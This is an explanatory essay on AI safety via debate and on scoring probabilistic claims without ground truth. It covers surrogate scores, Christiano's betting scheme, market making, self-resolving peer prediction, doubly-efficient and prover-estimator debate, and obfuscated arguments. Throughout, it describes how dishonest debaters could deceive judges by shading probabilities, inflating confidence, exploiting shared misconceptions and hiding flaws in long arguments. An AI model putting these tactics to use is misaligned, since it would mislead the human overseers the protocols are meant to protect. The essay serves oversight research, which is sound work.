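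The correction makes individual scores noisier. If the registry is always right, Alice's lead over Bob exceeds two standard errors after about 54 debates. If it is wrong 10% of the time and we use the surrogate score, she needs about 90 debates, and at 40% she needs about 1,600. At 50% the registry is no better than a coin toss, so no formula can correct the scores.

Organisers also have to get the error rate right. If they assume 10% errors but the registry is perfect, the surrogate score rewards Alice for saying 75%. Overestimating the error rate encourages overconfidence, and underestimating it encourages excessive caution. Measuring the rate directly requires comparing a sample of entries with better evidence, which may not exist for a question that nobody can settle.

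### Checking one case in a thousand

A claim about a large set of cases is easier to score, because the organisers can check one case even if they can't check them all. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) uses this idea in a kind of proof. A powerful prover gives an answer to a weak verifier, who runs a quick random test and pays the prover according to the result. The payments are set so that only the right answer maximises the prover's expected earnings. This method assumes that the prover wants to earn as much as possible, whereas an ordinary interactive proof requires the verifier to be able to catch a prover who lies.

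Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records, and an expert needs an hour to decide whether a record shows a certain side effect. A debater has checked them all and found the side effect in 700. After she states that number, the organiser draws one record at random and spends an hour checking it. Azar and Micali's payment is 2 minus twice the Brier score of the stated proportion for that record.

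| Stated count | Payment if the record shows the side effect | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment when the true count is 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 700 | 1.82 | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| 950 | 1.995 | 0.195 | 1.455 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.40 |

The organiser never verifies the count, and could hardly tell 700 from 950 by looking at one record. The organiser trusts the figure because the debater knew the true proportion, had to commit before the draw, and would have lost money on average by stating anything else.

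Azar and Micali apply the method to a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables. The prover says how many of the possible settings make the formula true, and the verifier tests one setting at random. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, far too many to check, but the prover needs to send only one message and the verifier needs to run only one test. If the two may exchange many messages, these proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues reached with debate.

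These results depend on a prover who can compute anything and cares about any difference in expected payment, however small. In the hospital example, saying 701 instead of 700 lowers the debater's expected payment by two millionths of a unit. If reading takes effort, she will probably read only 100 of the records and estimate the proportion from those, which lowers her expected payment by about 0.004. The check rules out large exaggerations but gives her little reason to be exact, and such small differences in reward would be hard to detect in training.

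The claim also has to be a proportion of cases that somebody can check individually. Alice's 70% isn't one, because no patient's record shows whether that patient would have survived without the drug. The organisers could instead collect 1,000 older drugs with similar early evidence and known results, and draw one of those to check. Alice and Bob would then argue over which older drugs count as similar. If Bob persuades the organisers to use a more promising set in which 95% worked, the check will confirm his figure.

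### Betting on the judge's conclusion

When the organisers have no record and no case to check, they can score a claim against the judge's own conclusion. *Of arguments and wagers* (Christiano, 2020) describes a way to do this with bets. Paul Christiano wrote the essay in 2014, four years before he and his co-authors proposed AI safety via debate. His aim in the essay was to delegate decisions to very intelligent machines while using little of a human overseer's time.

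Alice and Bob disagree, and both want to convince Judy, who has less time and knowledge than they do. Assume for now that Judy could settle the question if she thought about it for long enough. Before she starts, she offers them an even-odds bet on what she will end up believing, rather than on the facts. Whoever she disagrees with pays the other $100. If one of them refuses the bet, Judy treats the matter as settled and saves her time. If both accept, she hears the arguments and picks a winner.

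Judy can learn more by asking each side what odds they would bet at. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of convincing her. These chances add up to more than 1, so at least one of the two debaters is too confident. Judy can profit by betting against both, with each risking $200 to win $100. Whoever wins the argument gets $100 from her and the loser gives her $200, so she makes $100 whatever she decides.

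Judy then raises the stakes. Either the debaters back down until they would bet at nearly the same odds, which gives her a probability without her having to hear the case, or her guaranteed profit grows large enough to pay for her time. If it does, she takes the bets and hears the case. Her profit doesn't depend on the verdict, so it gives her no reason to favour either side.

The method also works when both debaters expect the same conclusion. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that Judy will conclude that the drug works, and Bob thinks there is a 95% chance. Judy can pay Alice 71 cents for a promise of $1 if Judy reaches that conclusion, and sell Bob the same promise for 94 cents. She keeps 23 cents whatever she concludes. About 435 such pairs of trades would pay for an hour she values at $100.

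#### Smaller claims and a budget of minutes

Bets on the main question save Judy some time at best. Christiano expects more from bets on the claims within an argument. Alice might summarise one trial, and Bob might reply that its analysis is too flawed to use. Either can challenge a summary by offering one they think represents the evidence better. They then bet on which version Judy would find more helpful, and she looks into it only if the gap between their odds is large enough to pay for her time. Claims made in that dispute can lead to further bets.

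Judy has to read each claim as she would have understood it at the start. In Christiano's example, Bob calls an algorithm "efficient". He can't win by explaining later that the word has a technical meaning, unless Judy would have taken it that way at first. The same rule would stop Bob from calling a drug's benefit "significant" and later saying he only meant statistically significant.

Christiano illustrates the process with a dispute about the number of trees in North America. If Alice and Bob know all the facts and one of them lies, the other can ask for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, then for smaller regions, until they disagree about the trees on a single hill. When they have different information, neither can be sure of winning such a dispute, so their odds fall between 0 and 1. If each thinks they have a 60% chance of winning, going to Judy means both bet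 at poor odds and she keeps the difference, so they may prefer to settle it themselves by doing more research or asking an expert.

In a long argument, "attention points" replace the dollars, with one point worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. The debaters start with as many points as she is willing to spend minutes, and anyone who runs out can make no more claims. To stop luck from deciding the result, Christiano suggests that debaters making N similar claims should risk at most 1/√N of the total points on each. With 60 minutes and 100 claims, they could risk up to six minutes on each claim. Judy would spend at most one hour, although checking every claim for six minutes would take ten.

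#### Do the odds measure a probability?

The commenter cousin_it objected that the odds wouldn't reflect the probability of anything, because they depend on whether Alice or Bob is richer or more willing to take risks. If Bob can afford to lose thousands and Alice can't, he may keep betting at 95% after she has dropped out. Another commenter, Sebastian Marshall, pointed out that even someone who is 99% sure might refuse to bet at 80 to 1, because finding a willing opponent is a sign that the person who is sure has missed something.

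Christiano replied that the scheme needs only one side to be willing to risk as much as Judy's time is worth. That side can force her to hear the case, however rich the other side is. If nobody will risk that much on the conclusion they expect her to reach, she can give the debaters a budget of her minutes to bet with.

This reply deals with large disagreements, where somebody has good reason to call Judy in. When the disagreement is too small to justify calling her, the odds can still depend on who is more willing to take risks. This matters less for AI debaters if their training maximises the average number of points they win, since that makes them indifferent to risk.

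A yes-or-no verdict also hides how confident the judge is. Suppose Judy would study the trials properly, conclude that the drug has a 70% chance of working, and side with the more likely answer. She is then certain to say that it works, so anyone who can predict her will bet at 100%. For the bets to reflect her 70%, they would have to pay out in proportion to her final belief, so that a contract worth up to $1 pays 70 cents if she ends at 70%.

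### Predicting where the judge will end up

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, trains one model to predict the judge's final probability and another to change that prediction. The procedure for a yes-or-no question is:

1. The predictor estimates how probable a human judge will think the claim is at the end of the procedure.
2. The adversary, having seen the estimate, writes an argument intended to move it as far as possible in either direction.
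3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.
4. The judge reads all the arguments and states a probability, which the developers use to train the predictor.

After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary. The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. Someone who could change the event's probability would profit by doing so unless the price already reflected the change. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody can move the probability any further. Hubinger applies the same reasoning to arguments. If the predictor's estimate is stable, no argument the adversary can find should change the judge's mind.

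For this to work, each argument's reward must depend only on the immediate shift it causes. An adversary that planned ahead could release a study one detail at a time and collect a reward for each. Hubinger notes the same weakness in Katja Grace's earlier proposal to buy the truth from a liar by paying them whenever they change your mind.

Market making also requires more of the judge than debate does, because the judge has to reach the right conclusion rather than just recognise the better of two arguments. One commenter gave the example of adding up a long list of numbers when each argument can refer to only two of them. With 1,000 numbers, debaters can find a false total in about 10 steps by halving the list, as Bob did with the primes, but a market-making judge would need to see about 1,000 arguments. The gap narrows if the adversary can quote the predictor's totals for shorter lists,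 provided the judge has good reason to trust those totals.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version with 16 language models. Each model played both roles, stopping when the last three estimates were within 20 percentage points of one another or after ten estimates. They then compared the accuracy of the first and last answers. Qwen3 models gained 6 to 10 points on average, depending on the benchmark. GPT and Llama models mostly gained less, and both families lost about a point on average on a test of judgements about justice. The two open-weight GPT models lost accuracy on four of the five benchmarks.

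These results are limited evidence for Hubinger's proposal, because the market maker estimated whether a claim was true rather than predicting a human judge's final belief. Gho and colleagues also used yes-or-no tasks with known answers, assumed that both sides argued in good faith, and measured accuracy rather than calibration. Their stopping rule would treat successive estimates such as 70%, 80% and 90% as settled, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between Alice's figure and a much more confident one.

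### When the judge ends at 90%

Suppose the evidence about the drug supports 70%, but the judge will end the debate at 90%. The organisers penalise each report by its squared distance from the judge's final probability. Alice's report of 70% gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04, and Bob's 95% gets only 0.05² = 0.0025. A report of 90% would get no penalty. The log score and any other proper score would also give their best result at 90%.

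Alice can improve her score by reporting the judge's mistaken view instead of her own reading of the trials. Hubinger's predictor would learn to do the same, and it would reproduce the error more closely as it got better at predicting the judge. Proper scoring can't prevent this, because 90% is an accurate forecast of what the judge will think.

The adversary gives market making some protection. If the judge is heading for 90% and a clear explanation of the trials' weaknesses would bring that down to 70%, the adversary earns a large reward for giving it. The error remains only if no available argument corrects it, or if another argument pushes the judge back up. Hubinger recognises that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one. He proposes letting the adversary question earlier versions of itself, so that it can expose lies. Because an inflated reading of accurate figures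 contains no lie, this would help less against it.

It also helps to separate predicting the judge's conclusion from trying to influence it. In Christiano's scheme, Bob both bets on Judy's conclusion and tries to persuade her, so he can win his bet by making her more confident than the trials justify. Hubinger's predictor makes no arguments. The New York University debates did not separate the roles, and neither do the models of feature debate, which also score debaters on the judge's belief.

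### Scoring people against one another

Peer prediction scores people's reports against other people's reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains that truthful and informative answers help predict the state of the world, so they also help predict what other people will say. It proposes using peer prediction to evaluate and train language models when the available experts are honest but weak and easy to exploit.

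Rewarding people only for matching each other doesn't work. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the evidence, the drug has a 50% chance of working. Carol and Dave then read one study each, and each study points the right way 70% of the time. Carol's study is favourable, so she now thinks the drug has a 70% chance of working. There is a 58% chance that Dave's study is favourable too, in which case he will honestly report 70%. Otherwise he will report 30%. His report averages about 53%. If Carol's score depends on how close she is to Dave, her best report is therefore 53%, which leaves out most of what she learned.

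If Dave sees Carol's report before giving his own, she no longer has to guess at an uninformed colleague's view. When she says 70% and he believes her, his updated probability will also average 70%, but she can now mislead him. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives an example in which a reporter believes 49% and the next person knows almost nothing. If she is honest, they both report about 49%, and her log score is about −0.69 (using natural logarithms). If she says 99%, the next person believes her and says about 99% too, and her score rises to about −0.06 because two confident reports that agree score better than two uncertain ones.

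#### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues remove most of this incentive by scoring each person against somebody who arrives much later and has seen a lot more evidence:

1. Reporters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier reports, and gives a probability.
2. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
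3. The last person's probability becomes the target. Earlier reporters earn a log score according to how much closer they moved the previous report to that target.
4. The last few people receive a flat fee, because not enough others came after them.

A lie near the start affects the final report less and less as other people add independent evidence. The proof puts an upper limit on the remaining effect, which depends on how informative each person is. If everyone has a piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time, 45 later reporters guarantee that a lie changes the expected final report by at most one percentage point. If each piece is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. An organiser who wants to score 20 people on average would need about 65 reporters in the first case and 31 in the second.

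With enough later reporters, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that reporters are rational and indifferent to risk, and that they start from the same prior. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, as with separate studies whose errors are unrelated.

Other equilibria remain. Everyone can ignore their evidence and repeat the same figure, but then almost everyone earns nothing because nobody improves on the previous report. A worse equilibrium appears if the organisers save time by scoring each person against someone a fixed, even number of places later. Reporters can then alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each report completely contradicts the one before it, perfectly matches its target and earns an infinite payment. Using the last reporter as everyone's target prevents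 this.

Liu and Chen cite experiments with an earlier kind of peer prediction in which people settled into dishonest equilibria more often than honest ones. Srinivasan and colleagues left tests of their own market to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, warns against replacing Srinivasan and colleagues' design with an ordinary market that pays out at its own final price, because traders would be betting on each other's bets, as in a financial bubble, and nothing would tie the price to the truth. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications at its final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected it to settle on the actual results, so the review doesn't count it as evidence that the method works.

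#### Agreeing on the same mistake

The independence assumption is hard to meet in a debate. Alice and Bob have read the same trials, and a third person who reads them adds little independent evidence. Copies of one language model may all misread a trial the same way.

Suppose a popular review overstates the evidence. Everyone else reports 90%, and only Alice notices the flaw, which brings the figure down to 70%. If later reporters don't understand or believe her, the market will finish at 90%. She then does better by keeping quiet about the flaw, because moving the report to 70% loses her 0.17 bits compared with repeating the 90%. If the organisers could score her against the real outcome, the same correction would earn her 0.22 bits on average.

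Liu and Chen's method for finding error rates without an answer key has a similar weakness. The organisers put each of many questions to three people and measure how often one person says yes, how often two people both do, and how often all three do. If people's errors are independent, the organisers can calculate the average error rates from these frequencies, provided they also know whether yes or no is more often the true answer. Without that knowledge, they couldn't distinguish a group of honest people from a group who all swapped the two answers. Once they have the error rates, they can use one person's answer as a noisy record for scoring another's with the surrogate formula. On data from a forecasting competition, the resulting scores were close to the participants' real Brier scores.

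But if all three people copied the same flawed review, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rate as zero. The surrogate score would then measure claims against the review as if it were the truth. Asking more people who rely on the review would only make the organisers more certain that the error rate was zero.

### Choosing a target

Organisers can score claims against an imperfect record when somebody eventually documents the outcome, such as whether patients return to hospital within a month, as long as they can measure how often the record is wrong. For claims about large collections, such as how many papers in a field contain a particular statistical error, they can check a random sample. In both cases, the target depends on facts that the debaters can't change by arguing.

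The judge's later belief is the right target when the question is about human judgement. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' caffeine example, the debater has to forecast the raters' answers, which are treated as the truth. For a factual question, this target is only as good as the judge. Peer prediction is better suited to questions such as the effect of a policy or the state of the economy decades from now, when many people hold separate pieces of evidence, but it is a poor choice when they have all learned from the same source.

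For Alice and Bob's drug, a small follow-up trial with a known error rate would be better than any number of opinions. If no trial is possible, the organisers could use the judge's final belief, after testing the judge on similar drugs whose effects are known. If drugs that the judge rates at 90% work only 70% of the time, the organisers can score the debaters against 70% instead. This correction works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on unsettled questions as on settled ones. Debaters in training would also have a reason to look for cases where it fails, because there they could still score better by making the judge overconfident.

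## Can each step of an argument carry its own probability?

A debater's reasons can be as uncertain as the conclusion they support. In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater can win by finding a flaw in one of the opponent's points, whereas human debating contests penalise a speaker who leaves any point unanswered. The one-flaw rule keeps debates short, but judges may find it unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one is misleading, the judge may still want to believe the moving one.

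The one-flaw rule suits a proof, which fails if any step fails, but it doesn't suit an argument built from many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose there are five independent findings, each of which would on its own raise the drug's chance of working from 50% to 60%. Together they raise it to 88%. If Bob refutes one, the other four still give 84%, so the rule would let him win the debate even though he barely changed the probability.

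With the confidence figures that Irving and colleagues proposed for each point, Bob would gain nothing by showing that a finding is weak if Alice had already said so. She has to say both whether the finding is true and how strongly it supports the drug, because an accurately reported trial can still be poor evidence.

### Ten steps at 95%

Small overstatements matter most when an argument needs every step to hold. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 90% per step, it is about 35%. So a debater can make a probably false conclusion look probably true by adding five percentage points to each step. Each exaggeration looks too small to argue about, and the judge would need about 144 yes-or-no answers to tell 90% from 95% by two standard errors.

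Multiplying the figures like this assumes that the steps are independent. If the ten steps always hold or fail together, 95% per step gives 95% for the conclusion. If no two of them ever fail together, it gives 50%. Debaters can avoid the problem by stating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones hold. The product is then correct however the steps are related.

### Drawing the argument one step at a time

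Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their doubly-efficient debate protocol around conditional probabilities of this kind. It is "doubly-efficient" because the judge and the honest debater both need only limited computing power. The debate is about what would happen if somebody carried out a long procedure in full. In the caffeine example, the procedure is to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what is left with a standard statistical model. Most of these steps are mechanical, but whether a study is clearly flawed is a matter of human opinion.

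Alice claims that the procedure would answer yes at least two times in three, and Bob disputes this. Either of them may be dishonest. They break the procedure into steps with yes-or-no results and take them in order:

1. Alice states the probability that the next step comes out yes, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole-number part.
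3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the step comes out yes. Otherwise it comes out no.
4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute Alice's latest figure.
5. If he disputes it, the judge puts that one question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it isn't.
6. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

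Suppose Alice gives a 75% chance that a rater would call a certain study flawed. She then supplies the number 0.4 and Bob supplies 0.9. These add up to 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. Because 0.3 is below 0.75, the study counts as flawed and is left out of the review. If the result had been 0.8, the study would have stayed in.

As long as one debater picks a number uniformly at random, the draw is uniform whatever the other picks. This prevents a dishonest debater from rigging the random steps of a simulated future, a problem that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) reduces the protocol to a few lines of code. Alice gives a probability. If Bob accepts it, the program draws the step. If he rejects it, the verifier decides and the debate ends.

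### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee depends on how sensitive the procedure is to small errors in people's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a procedure K-Lipschitz if changing the chance of a yes on every human question by at most δ changes the chance of a final yes by less than K times δ. K is the Lipschitz constant.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. One is the average, which moves by at most one percentage point when everyone's chance of saying yes shifts by one point. The other is whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which a single changed answer reverses. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer, the odd-or-even result matches the usual one only about 57% of the time. The researchers consider it almost meaningless to ask for such a statistic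 when the answers come from people.

The theorem covers any yes-or-no problem that a K-Lipschitz procedure can solve in T steps, meaning that the procedure outputs yes more than two thirds of the time when the right answer is yes, and less than one third of the time when it is no. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5. If it is no, Alice wins against an honest Bob with probability at most 2/5. Both bounds hold whatever the dishonest debater does, even with unlimited computing power.

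At worst, a single debate is therefore only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but repeating the debate helps. If each debate has a 60% chance of reaching the right verdict, the majority verdict of about 130 debates is right 99% of the time.

The theorem only separates probabilities of at least two thirds from those of at most one third, so it treats 70% and 95% alike. The inequalities in its proof distinguish them. If a procedure returns yes 70% of the time, they imply that an honest Alice wins at least 66% of debates and an honest Bob limits her to 74%. If it returns yes 95% of the time, the limits are 90% and 98%. Organisers could therefore estimate the probability by repeating the debate and counting how often Alice wins.

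This probability describes the procedure, which may not be what the organisers want to know. If the reviewers all put the drug's chances at 70%, they would all answer yes, as with Judy's yes-or-no verdicts. For the procedure to give 70%, its instructions would have to tell reviewers to choose their answers at random, weighted by their own probabilities.

The debaters do more work than the judge. At each step, both honest debaters have to estimate how people would answer by simulating human answers, which takes on the order of K² × log T simulations per step and K² × T × log T for the whole debate. The judge asks real people about at most one step and collects on the order of K² answers. The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict people accurately, and that people could have checked the whole argument given enough time. It does not protect against obfuscated arguments, which contain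 a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* gives a version of the theorem that the proof checker Lean can verify. It covers whether the right side wins often enough and how many questions each party asks, but not other computing time or memory.

### Twenty million opinions about one step

The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute doesn't depend on the length of the argument, so a review with a million steps costs the judge no more than one with a thousand if K is the same. However, the number is very large. The paper sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect

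r = 192 × d² × ln 100

answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. The judge then rules against Alice if her figure differs from the observed share by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points.

| Lipschitz constant | Example | Gap at which Alice loses | Answers per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Human answers carry a tenth of the weight | 1.7 points | about 199,000 |
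| 1 | The average of many answers | 0.17 points | about 19.9 million |
| 10 | Ten steps that must all hold | 0.017 points | about 2 billion |

Carrying out the whole procedure once with real people takes one answer per judgement. When K is 1, this takes fewer answers than settling a dispute unless the procedure contains more than about 20 million judgements. For ten steps that must all hold, carrying out the procedure takes ten answers, while settling a dispute takes two billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their theorem saves a meaningful amount of work only when K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

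The constants in the paper are larger than necessary. The Lean version uses different ones, and the paper advises readers to trust those if in doubt. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 3.3 million answers are enough for the same reliability. If the organisers also set d to 20K, the same proof still shows that an honest Alice wins at least 59% of the debates she should win and a dishonest one wins at most 43%. This takes about 59,000 answers per dispute, which is still far more than anyone would collect to decide whether one study is flawed.

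Most of the raters' answers are needed only to catch very small errors. If Alice says 75% and only half of all raters would agree, 16 answers are enough to put her figure two standard errors from the expected share of 50%. A judge could sample in stages and stop early when the figure is badly wrong.

When the answers are fixed facts, debate requires far less of the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the debate and the input the judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. About 20 are enough for an input of a million bits. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads that step's label, which is 20 binary digits long if there are a million steps, and checks the step. The paper leaves open how much more the judge must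 read when steps depend on human judgement.

Organisers can also reduce the cost by replacing the raters with a model. Irving and colleagues propose training one to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Such a model could supply millions of answers or give the probability directly, but the debaters would then be forecasting the model's output, including any mistakes it has learned.

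#### Objections with nothing to lose

Twenty million answers per dispute would be tolerable if disputes were rare, as they would be if Alice and Bob were both honest. But if Bob cares only about winning, he has a reason to object whenever the draws are going against him. If Alice's figure is accurate, his objection succeeds at most one time in fifty, but that is still better than certain defeat, and the judge has to give the twenty million answers whether or not it succeeds.

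Irving and colleagues describe the same behaviour in the board game Go, where a player who is behind starts risky fights because losing by more is no worse. They suggest that the judge could give Alice any score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of that score. A failed objection could then lower Bob's score more than an ordinary defeat would. The theorem doesn't cover this change, and too large a penalty would discourage Bob from making honest objections when he isn't sure of his own estimate.

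### Errors too small to dispute

Under the protocol, an honest Bob objects only if Alice's figure differs from his own estimate of people's answers by 1/(2d) or more, because his estimate is imprecise. With K = 1, this is a third of a percentage point. Smaller errors usually go unpunished, so Alice can shade every figure in whichever direction helps her. She has no reason to report her exact credence, as she would under a proper score, and only needs to stay close enough to avoid losing a dispute.

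The Lipschitz condition limits how much Alice's exaggerations can change the conclusion. The proof allows for an error of up to 1/d at every step, and the probability of a final yes then changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. Alice can therefore exaggerate by up to 1/d at each of a thousand steps and still raise that probability by less than one percentage point.

This limit fails if the organisers underestimate K. In a chain of 1,000 required steps, each with a 99.9% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being right. If Alice says 100% at every step, she overstates each probability by only 0.1 percentage points. That is too little for Bob to dispute under the settings for K = 1, so the conclusion comes out as certain. The true K for this chain is about 1,000. With the correct settings, Bob would object, but the judge would need about 20 trillion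 answers to resolve his objection.

It is therefore better to avoid such arguments than to check them more precisely. A debater could replace one long chain with several shorter arguments for the same conclusion, so that the conclusion still has support if one of them fails. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make this preference a rule in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors in its subclaims.

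### When people make the same mistake

More answers help when people's errors are random. If each rater has a 70% chance of judging a study correctly and their errors are independent, a majority of 25 raters is right about 98% of the time. But if a misleading feature of the study lowers each rater's chance to 30%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding raters makes a wrong answer more likely.

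Suppose the researchers stopped one of the drug trials early because the results looked good. Stopping then tends to exaggerate the benefit, but most raters don't know this, and 90% of them call the trial sound. Alice does know, but she has to state the mistaken figure of about 90%, or Bob will object and win. The same problem arises when debaters are scored on the judge's final belief. The judge's 20 million answers would measure the raters' mistaken opinion very precisely.

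Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn in their slides on the paper that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. The theorem does not protect against this. They also leave open how to separate randomness in the world from the judge's lack of knowledge. If 75% of answers are yes, three quarters of people may be sure of yes and the rest sure of no, or it may be that everyone finds the question close and would answer differently on another day.

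One defence is to rely on computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, which Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call robust in *How to Avoid Debate*. Robustness allows for a few completely wrong answers, which is closer to the effect of a shared misconception than the small errors in every answer covered by the Lipschitz condition. Chen and her colleagues argue that human judgement is so error-prone that an output which depends on every answer means little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. For the early-stopped trial, a majority vote would repeat the mistake, but a different question might avoid it. For example, most raters could probably say whether a coin-tosser who stops after a lucky run has shown that the coin is biased.

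#### Letting the opponent strike out answers

Irving discusses the problem in a post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He notes that a procedure can overcome noise by repeating a question enough times, but must find different questions to get around a systematic error. That is a lot to require of every procedure, so he starts from the weaker assumption that people may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones.

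To allow for this, the protocol lets Bob choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace their human answers with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if any such set of answers were wrong. In the drug debate, Bob could override the raters' approval of the early-stopped trial, and Alice would need enough other evidence to reach her conclusion.

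Bob's set would usually be far too large to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The organisers ask Cliff about each question as it comes up, and reset him every time so he can't adapt to earlier answers. They also test him on a random sample of questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Irving acknowledges a weakness in this approach, which is that Cliff may need to have worked out a great deal about the debate before it begins.

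The fraction of wrong answers also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can produce very unusual questions, all of which could fall within that 1%. The organisers can see which questions the debaters produce, but would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

A commenter on the post raised the opposite problem. Questions about any one topic are a tiny part of all questions, so Bob could strike out every answer that bears on this drug and stay well within 1%. Alice would then have no way to win, however good her evidence. The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. The replies suggest estimating it by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, or raising ε until the debates stop producing useful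 work and then lowering it a little. The second method finds the largest ε that the debates can tolerate, which may be lower than the rate at which people are actually wrong.

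## What if neither debater can tell which step is weak?

A debater usually has to know where an argument goes wrong to refute it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest example concerns prime numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version with many intervals. Suppose a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes. Alice and Bob know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. Alice says it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses,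 he has a 99% chance of challenging a true claim. Even if he guesses right, Alice can divide that interval into 100 smaller ones, and he has to guess again.

Bob could instead explain why the quick test is reliable. But that explanation also has many steps, and Alice can reply that one of them must be wrong, though she doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in Alice's.

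Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because Bob could explain that mistakes in a proof are much easier to find than factors. They are more worried about arguments where the honest side has no such explanation.

### A recipe for hiding a mistake

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people about physics, and found that they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. A debater defending an answer that may be false picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer. After the debater repeats this many times, the argument either rests on something true or contains many useful false assumptions.

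An example from logic shows how a false claim can become hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks an unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because "A implies F" is false if A is true and true if A is false. She then defends each claim in the same way, which gives four claims with one falsehood among them. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

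Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano mapped less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each map already had about 30 claims. On the simplest claims, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

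Even when a proper scoring rule replaces wins and losses, small errors in the debaters' probabilities are hard to detect. If the correct probability for each step is 99.9% and the opponent says 100%, a judge would have to check about a thousand steps to find one that is wrong.

### Betting against the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

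1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw at that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, under an agreed rule such as "the claim is true if most of these are true".
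4. Bob says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. This gives every subclaim a probability and also shows which ones he expects to fail together.
5. The program draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and checks whether it would make the current claim true. The result settles Alice's bet from step 2.
6. Alice picks a subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 5 repeat, starting from Bob's probability for it.
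7. Once the subclaims are simple enough, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the chosen one, so that she can't tailor it to the dispute. A human judge rules on it, and this ruling settles her last bet.

For each bet, Alice receives

stake × a × (v − p),

and Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Here p is Bob's probability for the claim, and a is +1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she accepts it. The value v is 1 if the draw (or, at the end, the human judge) makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise.

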